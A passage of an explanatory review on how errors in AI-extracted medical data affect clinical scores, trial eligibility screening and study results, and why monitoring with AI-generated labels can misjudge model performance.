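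An AI model searched the notes for errors and proposed 13,678, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these by comparing the note with the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%). Some of these findings concern invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. Without them, 24.8% of notes have at least one finding.

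A scoring program would copy several of the remaining errors unchanged. A patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7%, but the note recorded 7.0%. Another patient's maternal grandmother had cancer, but the note recorded it in the mother, which would alter a score based on family history. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, yet the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A program that checks prescriptions against recorded allergies could then block a drug that the patient urgently needs.

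The number of notes judged faulty depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues had one of the two models review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, a second time with a different instruction. Under the original, stricter instruction, to refute a proposed error if the note was at all defensible, the model had upheld 9.3% of them. When told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, it upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with an upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The second company's model, using the stricter instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

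Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of these figures is the true rate. The errors that survived the strict review are probably real, since a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The two also upheld all 13 errors they saw that the strict review had rejected. This suggests that the strict count is too low rather than too high, although they may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown.

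For software, the strict count may be too low for another reason. The strict review upheld only 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%. A program that reads only the "past medical history" section will miss a diagnosis placed under another heading, even though a person who reads the whole note will find it.

The study did not include human-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. It also did not measure how many of the errors a clinician would catch before signing.

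### When one model reads what another wrote

Once a wrong statement is in the record, later models may repeat it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this with the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. A model summarized each hospital stay from its record.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the record. The final summaries were slightly worse than when the researchers inserted the same amount of copied human text. When inserted text made up half of the record, an AI judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale. This difference is only about half the variation between repeated runs, but the final summaries also became less similar to the clinicians' own summaries with all seven models tested. Copied notes that an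 AI had only reworded did not have this effect, so the cause was probably the content of the AI summaries and not their style.

The other experiment is closer to the false diabetes diagnosis. An AI model rewrote a passage of a note and then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of the record with and without the addition. They counted the diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared only in the summary of the altered record. For the main model, this happened in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does, although the difference was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

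The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as possible, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed, so a human reader may treat it with caution. A scoring program, however, often has only a yes-or-no field for diabetes. An extraction model that reads "possible diabetes" must enter yes, enter no, or leave the field empty. If it enters yes, the unconfirmed diagnosis could add a point to the patient's score, though Liu and colleagues did not test this step.

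A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated count in 22, but considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 were carried forward, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. For the experiment, the researchers added AI-written text to real hospital records and used only models they could run locally. The rates may therefore differ in a hospital where AI tools routinely write notes or where stronger models read them.

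### Should the model also apply the rule?

A hospital could skip the fixed rule and let the language model produce the final answer. Lu, Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on clinical guidelines in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026). They used AI coding models to help turn each guideline into code, then reviewed the code themselves. In one arm, a language model read the case and the guideline and made the decision. In the other, the model extracted the facts, the code used them to follow the guideline's branches, and the model wrote up the result.

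| Test | Language model | Model decides | Code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the correct conclusion | Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| MedGUIDE, multiple-choice accuracy | Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| LungCURE, exact lung cancer stage (English cases) | Qwen3-8B | 3.4% | 31.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 23.1% |

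On MEGA-CDP, using code to apply the guideline removed most of the errors, so the models had often extracted the right facts and then applied the guideline wrongly. Code made little difference on MedGUIDE because, as Lu and colleagues explain, the guideline can leave several options open and the model still has to choose among them.

In the staging test, the model had to search a long record for the size and spread of a lung tumour, which determine the cancer's stage. Using code multiplied the number of correct stages, but across three models and two languages, between 68% and 82% of stages were still wrong. These errors made the treatment plans worse. With Qwen2.5-7B on the Chinese cases, the plans scored 71.0 for agreement with the reference plans when the system received the correct stage, and 60.5 when it had to work out the stage itself. All the models in this study are small, so the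 results do not show how much today's strongest models would gain from fixed rules.

*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger system of the same type. An AI agent built a program in which a language model extracts values from notes and 55 coded calculators convert the units and do the arithmetic. On 1,100 notes, an AI judge accepted 94.45% of the answers and an exact text comparison accepted 87.55%, so the grading method changed the verdict on about 76 notes. Wu and colleagues reported only systems that had beaten a preset target and did not test a version without the calculators.

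A faulty fixed-rule script, such as the one for the Glasgow Coma Scale, repeats its mistake in every patient to whom it applies, whereas a language model may misapply a guideline for one patient and not the next. The script's fault is therefore more harmful until someone corrects it, but it is also easier to find because the same inputs always give the same wrong score.

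## How do these errors change who enters a trial or a study cohort?

A clinical trial admits only patients who meet its eligibility criteria, such as a diagnosis, an age range or a limit on a blood result. Researchers who study existing records choose a study cohort of patients in much the same way. When software applies the criteria to facts that an AI model extracted, an error can include an ineligible patient or exclude an eligible one.

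Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a trial and 1,000 of them (10%) are eligible. The software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. It selects 950 of the eligible patients and misses the other 50. It also selects 5% of the 9,000 ineligible patients, or 450. Of the 1,400 patients selected, 450 (32%) are ineligible.

Real records show the same effect. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, describe a study of 10,335 pairs of mothers and children. A research nurse compared the hospital's electronic data with the full charts for 996 pairs. The entry for childhood asthma was wrong in 10.4% of them, which sounds tolerable, but only 57% of the children with an asthma entry really had asthma. A cohort chosen by that entry would have been 43% wrong. (The nurse's sample favoured informative records, so the share among all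 the children may differ.)

Ineligible patients dilute a trial's result. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in the 950 eligible patients and does nothing for the others, a trial of all 1,400 people on the list will measure a reduction of 10 × 950 / 1,400, or 6.8 points. Detecting this smaller effect as reliably takes roughly twice as many patients.

### Ten criteria at once

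*Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in trial recruitment, gives the usual rule that patients are eligible only if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. If a model judges each of ten criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for 82% of patients (0.98¹⁰).

These errors exclude eligible patients far more often than they admit ineligible ones. The software selects an eligible patient only if the model judges all ten criteria correctly, so it misses 18% of them. It selects an ineligible patient who fails a single criterion only if the model misjudges that criterion and gets the other nine right, which happens 1.7% of the time (0.02 × 0.98⁹). In the hospital above, the software would miss 183 of the 1,000 eligible patients. Even if every ineligible patient failed just one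 criterion, it would wrongly select only 150 of the 9,000.

Older experiments show this loss of accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2023 system whose F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of selected cases that are correct, was 0.91 for single criteria and 0.81 for whole trials. But errors are rarely independent. Shaw and Shepherd point out that a wrong date of diagnosis also means the "health at diagnosis" data come from the wrong time, and it distorts the time from diagnosis to any later event. Linked errors like these affect fewer patients than independent errors would, so the real loss may be below 18%.

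### Nobody looks at the rejected patients

In the recruitment process that Ghosh and colleagues describe, experts review the selected patients before anyone contacts them. They may catch a wrongly selected patient then, or trial staff may do so when they check the criteria again at enrolment. The error takes up staff time and may disappoint the patient, but the trial stays sound. Normally, nobody rechecks a wrongly excluded patient. The heart patient whose ejection fraction was raised from 35% to 41% by a faulty mask would never appear on the list for a trial with a limit of 40%.

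Checking a sample of the rejected patients is possible but laborious. In the first example, the software rejects 8,600 patients, of whom 50, or one in 172, are eligible. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen charts from the rejected group has a 56% chance of finding no errors. Reading the charts of patients who failed only one criterion would be more efficient, provided the software stores the result for each criterion.

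Studies of past records have no enrolment visit where staff could catch wrongly included patients, so those patients stay in the cohort. In both trials and studies of past records, wrongly excluded patients may differ from other eligible patients. If software tends to reject people with incomplete records or unusually worded diagnoses, the cohort will under-represent them even if every patient in it is eligible.

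### How accurately do language models screen patients?

*Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges* (Tai and Tannier, 2025) provides a baseline. It tested seven small open models on data from a 2018 competition in which teams used the notes of patients with diabetes to judge whether each patient met 13 trial criteria. The test set had 86 patients. For each of six criteria, the table compares the F1 scores of the best small model and the best competition entry.

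| Criterion | Best small model | Best 2018 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Takes aspirin to prevent a heart attack | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Speaks English | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| HbA1c between 6.5% and 9.5% | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Heart attack in the past six months | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Drug abuse, current or past | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Makes own medical decisions | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Small models beat the 2018 systems on only one of the 12 reported criteria, aspirin. The 2018 systems relied mostly on hand-written rules, so a general-purpose model was not automatically an improvement. But the data licence ruled out commercial models, and the models tested were weak even by 2025 standards. According to Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4 had already scored 0.93 across all criteria on this data, slightly above the previous best of 0.91.

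A newer paper, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), introduces a screening system called VERDICT and tests it on 363 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2021, a public benchmark with human labels. VERDICT agreed with the labels on 83.8% of pairs when it used GPT-5-mini, 81.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69.7% with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-5-mini, its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the best system in which a language model made the whole decision. These models are all smaller than the strongest ones now available, which may do better.

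### VERDICT's reasons for each decision

VERDICT uses a language model to read the patient's record and a solver to decide eligibility. The model breaks the trial's criteria into single conditions and searches the record for evidence on each one. It marks a condition as observed if the record contains the answer, as imputed if a written policy supplies a default, and as unresolved if neither does. The solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the patient could still qualify given the known facts, VERDICT classifies the patient as eligible and lists its assumptions, so an unresolved condition never excludes anyone by itself. The system also reports the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as a cancer progressing to the stage that the trial requires.

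The developers traced the causes of all 59 disagreements between the GPT-5-mini version of VERDICT and the TREC labels. In 31 cases (8.5% of all decisions), VERDICT interpreted the criteria correctly but handled missing information differently from the people who made the labels. In 14, the labels reflected a trial's general relevance rather than strict eligibility. VERDICT misinterpreted the criteria in only 10 cases (2.8% of all decisions). Three others involved criteria that no chart can settle, and one trial description lacked its inclusion criteria. If a record doesn't mention hepatitis, for example, the hospital has to decide whether to count that as "no hepatitis", and a better model wouldn't remove the need for that decision.

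VERDICT's best result, 90.2% accuracy with GPT-4.1 on 552 pairs from an older benchmark, is weaker evidence. The original labels rated relevance for referral rather than eligibility, so the developers had a panel of five GPT-5 judges create eligibility labels, and a clinician checked a subset. The result therefore largely measures agreement with GPT-5, and GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company, may share its mistakes. The patient records in both benchmarks are also synthetic and probably tidier than real ones.

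VERDICT's developers tested the reasons that ordinary language-model screeners give for rejecting a patient. They edited patient records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then reran the screeners. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician considered about 80% of the sampled edits valid, so faulty edits explain only some of the unchanged decisions. A hospital that stores these explanations for audit may therefore not be recording the actual reasons for exclusion. In VERDICT, the reason always matches the decision because both come from the same calculation, but the solver can still reach a wrong decision if the language model overlooks a diagnosis.

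### Counting lines of therapy

Some eligibility criteria require judgement even from experts. Cancer trials often admit patients based on how many lines of therapy (successive courses of treatment) they have had. A new drug usually starts a new line, but planned maintenance after a transplant may not, and the definition varies between studies.

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested GPT-5-mini on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For an earlier study, clinicians had already decided which of the patients' 780 treatment changes began a new line of therapy. The model disagreed with them on 56 (7.2%). Patients averaged almost six changes each, so about three in ten had at least one error. An early error also shifts the count for every later line, unless another error cancels it.

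The errors were concentrated in a few situations. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Changes that involved a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of the changes and 34% of the errors, because the right answer depends on why the doctor ordered the transplant, which the record often omits. The model's confidence scores did little to help identify errors, since it rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10.

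Oni and colleagues therefore estimated reliability from clinicians' corrections. For each kind of decision, the estimated chance of error is

p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

n is the number of such decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they reversed, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide similar cases. If π is 0.1 and clinicians have reversed two of six decisions, p is 2.4 / 10, or 24%. C, the chance that a patient's whole history is right, is the product of the chances that each decision is right. A patient with three decisions at 95%, 95% and 76% has a C of 69%. Clinicians next review the patients with the lowest C, and the estimates improve with each round.

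The same numbers give a running estimate of the error left in the cohort:

residual error = sum of (1 − C) over unreviewed patients / all patients

In simulations with samples of 100 patients, this method reduced the true residual error to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 44.6% of patients. Reaching the same error required reviewing 62.2% of patients when they were chosen by the model's own confidence, and 81.9% when they were chosen at random. The running estimate overstated the residual error. By the time it fell to 5%, clinicians had typically reviewed 56% of patients and the true error was 2.1%.

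When the estimated error reached 5%, the true error was no higher than 5% in any of the 100 samples. All the samples came from the same 136 patients and overlapped heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent samples would be. The 5% residual error is an average over reviewed and unreviewed patients, so when clinicians have reviewed 44.6% of patients, about 9% of the unreviewed ones still have a wrong history. Even so, the method addresses the problem of the unseen patient better than most, because it estimates errors among people nobody has checked.

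### When errors bias a study's result

The effect of an error on a study depends on which patients it affects as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a side effect occurs in 20% of patients on a new drug and 10% of patients on an old one. If an AI model reads the side effect from the notes and gets a random 10% of patients wrong, whether or not they had the side effect, it records rates of 26% and 18%, and the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8. Random errors in a yes-or-no outcome generally make the difference between groups look smaller.

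If the model's error rate differs between treatments, it can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose the model misses 30% of the side effects only among patients on the new drug, perhaps because their doctors describe them in unfamiliar terms. The recorded rate for the new drug is then 14% instead of 20%, against 10% for the old drug, and the new drug looks much safer than it is. If the model misses side effects only among patients on the old drug, the new drug looks worse by comparison than it is.

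In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated this problem with 10,000 patient records and a drug set to raise the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0.

| Simulated AI reader | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at random for 15% of patients | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects on the new drug, 1% on the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects on the new drug, 30% on the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

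The least accurate reader produced the least biased estimate, and the two readers with nearly equal accuracy produced estimates that pointed in opposite directions. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to make this point, so the simulation can't show how common such patterns are. They found a similar problem in real data from a randomised trial of a school literacy programme. When eight language models re-marked the pupils' essays, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human markers. The model whose marks correlated best with the human marks did not produce the estimate closest to the human one.

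Error rates that differ between hospitals can create a false difference between treatments. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and 20% have a complication whichever drug they receive. Hospital A gives the new drug to 800 patients and hospital B gives it to 200, while the rest receive the old one. The AI model misses half of the complications at hospital A, where the notes have an unusual format, and none at hospital B. Across both hospitals, it records complications in 12% of patients on the new drug and 18% of those on the old one. Comparing patients within each hospital removes the false benefit, but a researcher has to know that the hospital matters.

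Errors that depend on the outcome can distort the cohort. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and 200 of them die within a year. Patients who die often leave long records from their last weeks, so a model might find the diagnosis in 95% of them but in only 70% of the survivors. A cohort chosen by the extracted diagnosis will contain 190 people who died and 560 who survived, and the death rate will appear to be about 25% instead of 20%.

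Randomisation gives some protection against these errors. If patients are screened before they are randomly assigned to treatments, screening errors affect both groups alike. The errors can dilute the measured effect or change which patients it applies to, but they don't favour one treatment. Studies of existing records lack this protection because they don't assign patients at random.

### Correcting the result afterwards

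Researchers can sometimes correct for extraction errors without finding each one. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) addresses a common commercial arrangement in which a data vendor extracts facts from records with AI and compares a sample with expert readings, but the researcher who buys the data receives only the AI's values. The researcher then uses Cox regression, the standard method for relating patients' characteristics to how soon an event such as death occurs.

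Sondhi asks vendors to report a calibration slope, which measures how much the true value changes, on average, when the extracted value changes by one unit. With a single characteristic, the correction is a division:

corrected effect = measured effect / calibration slope

If the slope is 0.8 and the measured effect is 0.48, the corrected effect is 0.60. With several characteristics, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope and captures errors that occur together. Sensitivity and specificity, which vendors usually report, are not enough for this calculation.

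In a simulation with 1,500 patients and a validation sample of 300, one yes-or-no characteristic had a true effect of 0.50, and the AI recorded it correctly for 76% of patients. The uncorrected analysis underestimated the effect by 0.256, about half. After correction, the average error was 0.015. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so in 3.8% of uncorrected runs and 94.4% of corrected ones. The correction worked less well when the relation between true and extracted values was not a straight line, with intervals for yes-or-no characteristics containing the true value in only 86% to 88% of runs.

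The method assumes that extraction errors don't depend on the outcome once the true value is known, and that event dates are correct. It therefore can't correct the errors in the example where the model finds more diagnoses among patients who died. Sondhi also states that the method doesn't cover cohorts selected on an AI-extracted variable, which excludes much of what an automated screener does.

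Shaw and Shepherd recommend a more flexible method, multiple imputation, that can handle errors in inclusion criteria. Experts check a random sample of records. Researchers then fit a statistical model to the sample to estimate how the true values relate to the recorded ones, and use it to fill in plausible true values for everyone else. They fill in these values several times, analyse each completed dataset and combine the results. A patient may qualify for the cohort in some versions and not in others, and the spread of results reflects this uncertainty. To recover wrongly excluded patients, the experts' sample has to include people the software rejected, because a sample of only selected patients holds no information about them.

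### Wrong variables from a script that runs

Before any of these analyses, researchers have to turn raw data into usable variables, and they increasingly ask AI models to write the code. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (*Agentic coding without the cloud*, 2026) tested eight open models that can run on a researcher's own computer, which matters when patient or survey data must stay there. The models had to produce 102 variables in 20 tasks from a British study that has followed young people from age 14 to 32. The researchers compared the results cell by cell with an expert-prepared version.

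The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9% of the variables right. The weakest model that produced any valid output, Ministral 3 14B, got 52.6% right although it created 95.4% of them, so a check that the expected columns existed would have missed most of its errors. Its scripts also ran without warnings, and its variables looked well-formed.

One of its mistakes concerned income at age 32. The script coded some missing answers as 1 instead of −1, so people without a valid answer entered the analysis as if they had given one. People who were in paid work at 19 earned about £39 less at 32 than the others in the correct data, but about £11 more in the faulty data. Another mistake, in the variable for sex, barely changed the results because the script still classified most people correctly.

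All six regressions that the researchers ran on Gemma's data gave exactly the correct result, even though about one in seven of its variables failed the cell-by-cell comparison. Most of the failures were in the coding of missing values. When the researchers left missing values out of the comparison, the share of Gemma's produced variables that were correct rose from 86.2% to 94.4%. Six simple regressions are too few to show that the remaining differences are harmless, and a study that selects its cohort by whether an answer is missing would depend on the missing-value codes.

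## Why can a monitoring system miss the error, or report one that is not there?

A model that worked well when a hospital installed it can deteriorate as scanners, patients or treatment practices change. Monitoring software should detect this by examining many artifacts together, whereas a gate checks one at a time, and raising an alarm if the model seems to have changed or become less accurate. Many products have no such monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

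### What a monitor compares

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review the available methods. A monitor can compare the model's recent inputs with earlier ones, or its recent outputs with earlier ones. Either way, it computes a distance between the two sets of data and raises an alarm if

distance(earlier data, recent data) > limit

If someone supplies the correct answers, known as reference labels, the monitor can measure performance directly. It then raises an alarm if

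recent performance < performance at validation − tolerance

Comparing new inputs with earlier ones requires no labels, so it can alert a hospital soon after a new scanner arrives. But the model may handle the new images well. False alarms also occur by chance. If a monitor tests 34 independent features of the data, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm in each round is 83%. Statisticians often divide the 5% by the number of tests, which prevents most false alarms but makes small real changes harder to detect.

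Comparing outputs can miss serious errors. Suppose the heart segmentation model starts leaving out a 12 mL slice in one patient in twenty. The average end-systolic volume falls by only 0.6 mL. If volumes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 40 mL, the averages of two batches of 1,000 patients will usually differ by more than that by chance. Comparing new data with earlier data also cannot reveal an error that the model has made since its first day, because the earlier data contain the same error.

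Labels address these problems, but the monitor must also track the right measure. In an older study that Guan and colleagues discuss, models for acute kidney injury ranked patients by risk about equally well for nine years, while the predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. A monitor that tracked only the ranking would have missed the drift.

Expert labels are also scarce, so hospitals and researchers often take labels from existing records, such as billing codes or radiologists' reports. Increasingly, a language model reads the report and records whether the patient has a given condition, such as pneumonia. The monitor then treats this label as correct, although it is also an AI output and nobody has checked it.

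### How a sensitivity of 90% appears as 50%

Let p be the prevalence of a disease, Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity of the monitored model, and Se′ and Sp′ those of the labeller, the model that extracts the labels. The labeller correctly marks a share p·Se′ of all patients as positive and wrongly marks a share (1 − p)(1 − Sp′) as positive, and the monitor counts both groups as cases.

Assume that the two models' errors are independent, meaning that the monitored model is no more likely to be wrong about the patients whom the labeller gets wrong. It then flags a fraction Se of the first group and a fraction 1 − Sp of the second:

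apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] / [p·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 patients (5%) have the disease. The labeller has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, so it gives positive labels to 950 patients who have the disease and 950 who don't. The monitored model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 855 of the 950 with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it, which is 950 of the 1,900 patients labelled positive. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 50% instead of 90%, while its specificity appears to be 89.8%, which is almost correct.

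The formula becomes simpler if q is the share of positive labels that are correct:

apparent sensitivity = q·Se + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)

In the example, q is one half, so the apparent sensitivity is 50%, halfway between the 90% of true cases and the 10% of healthy patients that the model flags. A real fall in sensitivity also looks half as large. If the true sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the monitor reports a fall from 50% to 40%.

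The share q depends on prevalence, so the reported sensitivity can change even when neither model has changed. With the same two models and a prevalence of 10%, the apparent sensitivity is 64%. If the disease is seasonal and its prevalence drops to 5%, the monitor reports 50%, a fall of 14 percentage points, although the model's true sensitivity is the same. A rise in prevalence can also hide a real fall in sensitivity. If prevalence doubles from 5% to 10% while the model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 69%, the monitor reports 50% before and after.

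An update to the labeller can also make the monitored model seem to have changed, because the labeller may start giving different answers. Guan and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later.

### A simulation of label noise

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) studied this distortion in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, using 10,000 artificial cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. They varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100% in one-point steps, tested models with different levels of accuracy and ran 5,000 random trials for each combination.

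At 10% prevalence, a perfect model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53% when the labeller's specificity was 90%. The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% at that specificity. At 90% prevalence, a labeller that missed a tenth of the cases made a perfect model's specificity appear to be about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise developers to make labellers as specific as possible for rare findings and as sensitive as possible for common ones.

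Many findings are rarer than the lowest prevalence in the simulation. The table shows the formula's results for a perfect model when the labeller misses no cases.

| Prevalence | Labeller specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

At a prevalence of 1%, even a labeller with 99% specificity makes a perfect model appear to miss half of the cases.

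Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that label errors probably make models look worse than they are. But their random trials generated the two models' errors independently, which made this result almost inevitable, because the apparent sensitivity is then an average of the true sensitivity and a much lower number. They acknowledge that real errors may depend on each other, which can make a model look better than it is.

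### When the report leaves out what the image shows

A labeller can extract a report's contents perfectly and still produce a wrong label for the image. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) examined this in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two older programs, CheXpert and NegBio, had extracted the collection's labels from radiologists' reports. For the audit, radiologists looked at the images from 2,160 examinations, with the reports available, and recorded whether the heart was enlarged.

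They found an enlarged heart in 1,080 examinations, but the extracted labels were positive in only 14 of these (1.3%). Of the 1,066 missed cases, the report denied the finding in 55 and did not mention it in 1,011. Of those 1,011, 979 carried the label "No Finding". The researchers suggest that hospital radiologists concentrate on the urgent question and often leave out stable or long-standing abnormalities. A stronger language model could not extract the omitted findings, because they are not in the reports.

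A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would flag about 960 of the 1,066 unlabelled enlarged hearts in these 2,160 examinations. The monitor would count every one as a false alarm, and the model's specificity would appear to be about 50% instead of 90%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers matched equal numbers of patients with and without an enlarged heart, so the condition was far more common in the sample than in a hospital. They also excluded patients who went to intensive care, and 92% of the sample carried the label "No Finding", which suggests unusually uneventful reports. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels scored 0.01 for an enlarged heart, 0.12 for partial lung collapse and 0.32 for fluid around the lungs. All three scores are low, and a hospital that monitors a model with report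 labels would need to measure agreement for its own labels.

### When the model and the monitor make the same mistake

In the 20,000-patient example, the monitored model's apparent sensitivity depends on how much its errors overlap with the labeller's. The model misses 100 true cases and wrongly flags 1,900 healthy patients. The labeller misses 50 cases and labels 950 healthy patients positive. If all of the labeller's mistakes are also the model's, the model flags 900 of the 950 correctly labelled cases and all 950 healthy patients labelled positive, so its apparent sensitivity is 1,850 / 1,900, or 97%. If the mistakes overlap as little as possible, it flags 850 of the correctly labelled cases and none of those healthy patients, so its apparent sensitivity is 850 / 1,900, or 45%. Each model's accuracy is the same in both situations.

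Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated limits for a model's apparent sensitivity when it is measured against an imperfect labeller. They assumed 10% prevalence, a model with 95% sensitivity and specificity, and a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model's apparent sensitivity could then be anywhere from 63% to 100%. Independent errors give 65%, which is close to the lower limit, and shared errors can raise the figure well above that.

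A monitor that reads the same faulty artifact as the pipeline will repeat its error. If a slice is missing from the heart mask, a monitor that recalculates the ejection fraction from that mask also gets 41% instead of 35% and reports perfect agreement. A monitor that reads the same source may share some of the pipeline's errors. For example, if a language model takes "Father has type 2 diabetes" as the patient's own diagnosis, a labeller from the same company may make the same mistake. Errors can also be shared through training data, as can happen with segmentation models. A model trained on X-ray reports may learn to ignore enlarged hearts that radiologists don't mention, and labels taken from such reports will then match its answers.

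*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence about AI judges, which are language models that grade another system's text. In one evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked for a pass or fail, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. In another study, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. This evidence concerns text, so it doesn't show how often two image models fail together, but it is a reason not to assume by default that models fail independently.

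### Checking against a small set of verified labels

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a statistical test with a known risk of false alarms. The monitor first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that clinicians consider acceptable. The starting assumption is

performance before − performance now ≤ τ

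and the monitor raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under it. A separate test asks whether errors have become concentrated in one group of patients.

The second step needs correct labels, so the proposal depends on making good use of a small number of them. Suppose a hospital can have experts verify 200 charts. At 5% prevalence, 200 random charts contain about ten true cases, too few to measure sensitivity. If the experts instead verify 200 charts that the labeller from the earlier example marked positive, they will find about 100 true cases. If the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, the model will have flagged about 90 of those cases, so the estimated sensitivity will be close to the true 90%, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

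This shortcut misses the cases that the labeller missed. If the two models share as many errors as possible, the same check gives 95% instead of 90%, because the experts never see the 50 cases that both models missed. These make up only one in 343 of the patients whom both models classify as healthy, so they are even harder to find by random sampling than wrongly excluded trial patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues still recommend reviewing a random sample of cases on which the AI and its judge agree, because reviewing only disagreements can't reveal a shared error.

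Dolin and colleagues also discuss active labelling, in which an algorithm chooses the cases whose labels would be most informative. If a hospital verified only the cases that are hardest for the model, the error rate among them would be higher than the overall rate, so the statistical test has to account for how the cases were selected. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that do this, but their position paper contains no experiment. It covers only models that predict a diagnosis or risk, and leaves systems that generate text for later work.

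If a hospital runs the labeller on the same set of verified cases every month, any change in its answers comes from the labeller and not from the patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest doing this for AI judges, and also having clinicians review recent cases, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling current patients.

### AEGIS: two questions instead of one

Monitoring becomes harder when the developer regularly retrains the model, because the hospital has to decide both whether the new version is good enough to install and whether the current one is still safe. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers these questions separately. It tests the new version on a fixed set of patients that the developer never uses for training, then approves it, approves it with closer monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. It also tests the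 current version on the newest batch of patients and raises an alarm if performance is below a minimum or has dropped by more than an allowed amount, or if the inputs have changed drastically. If the software rejects the new version and also raises an alarm, the current model may be unsafe and no replacement is ready.

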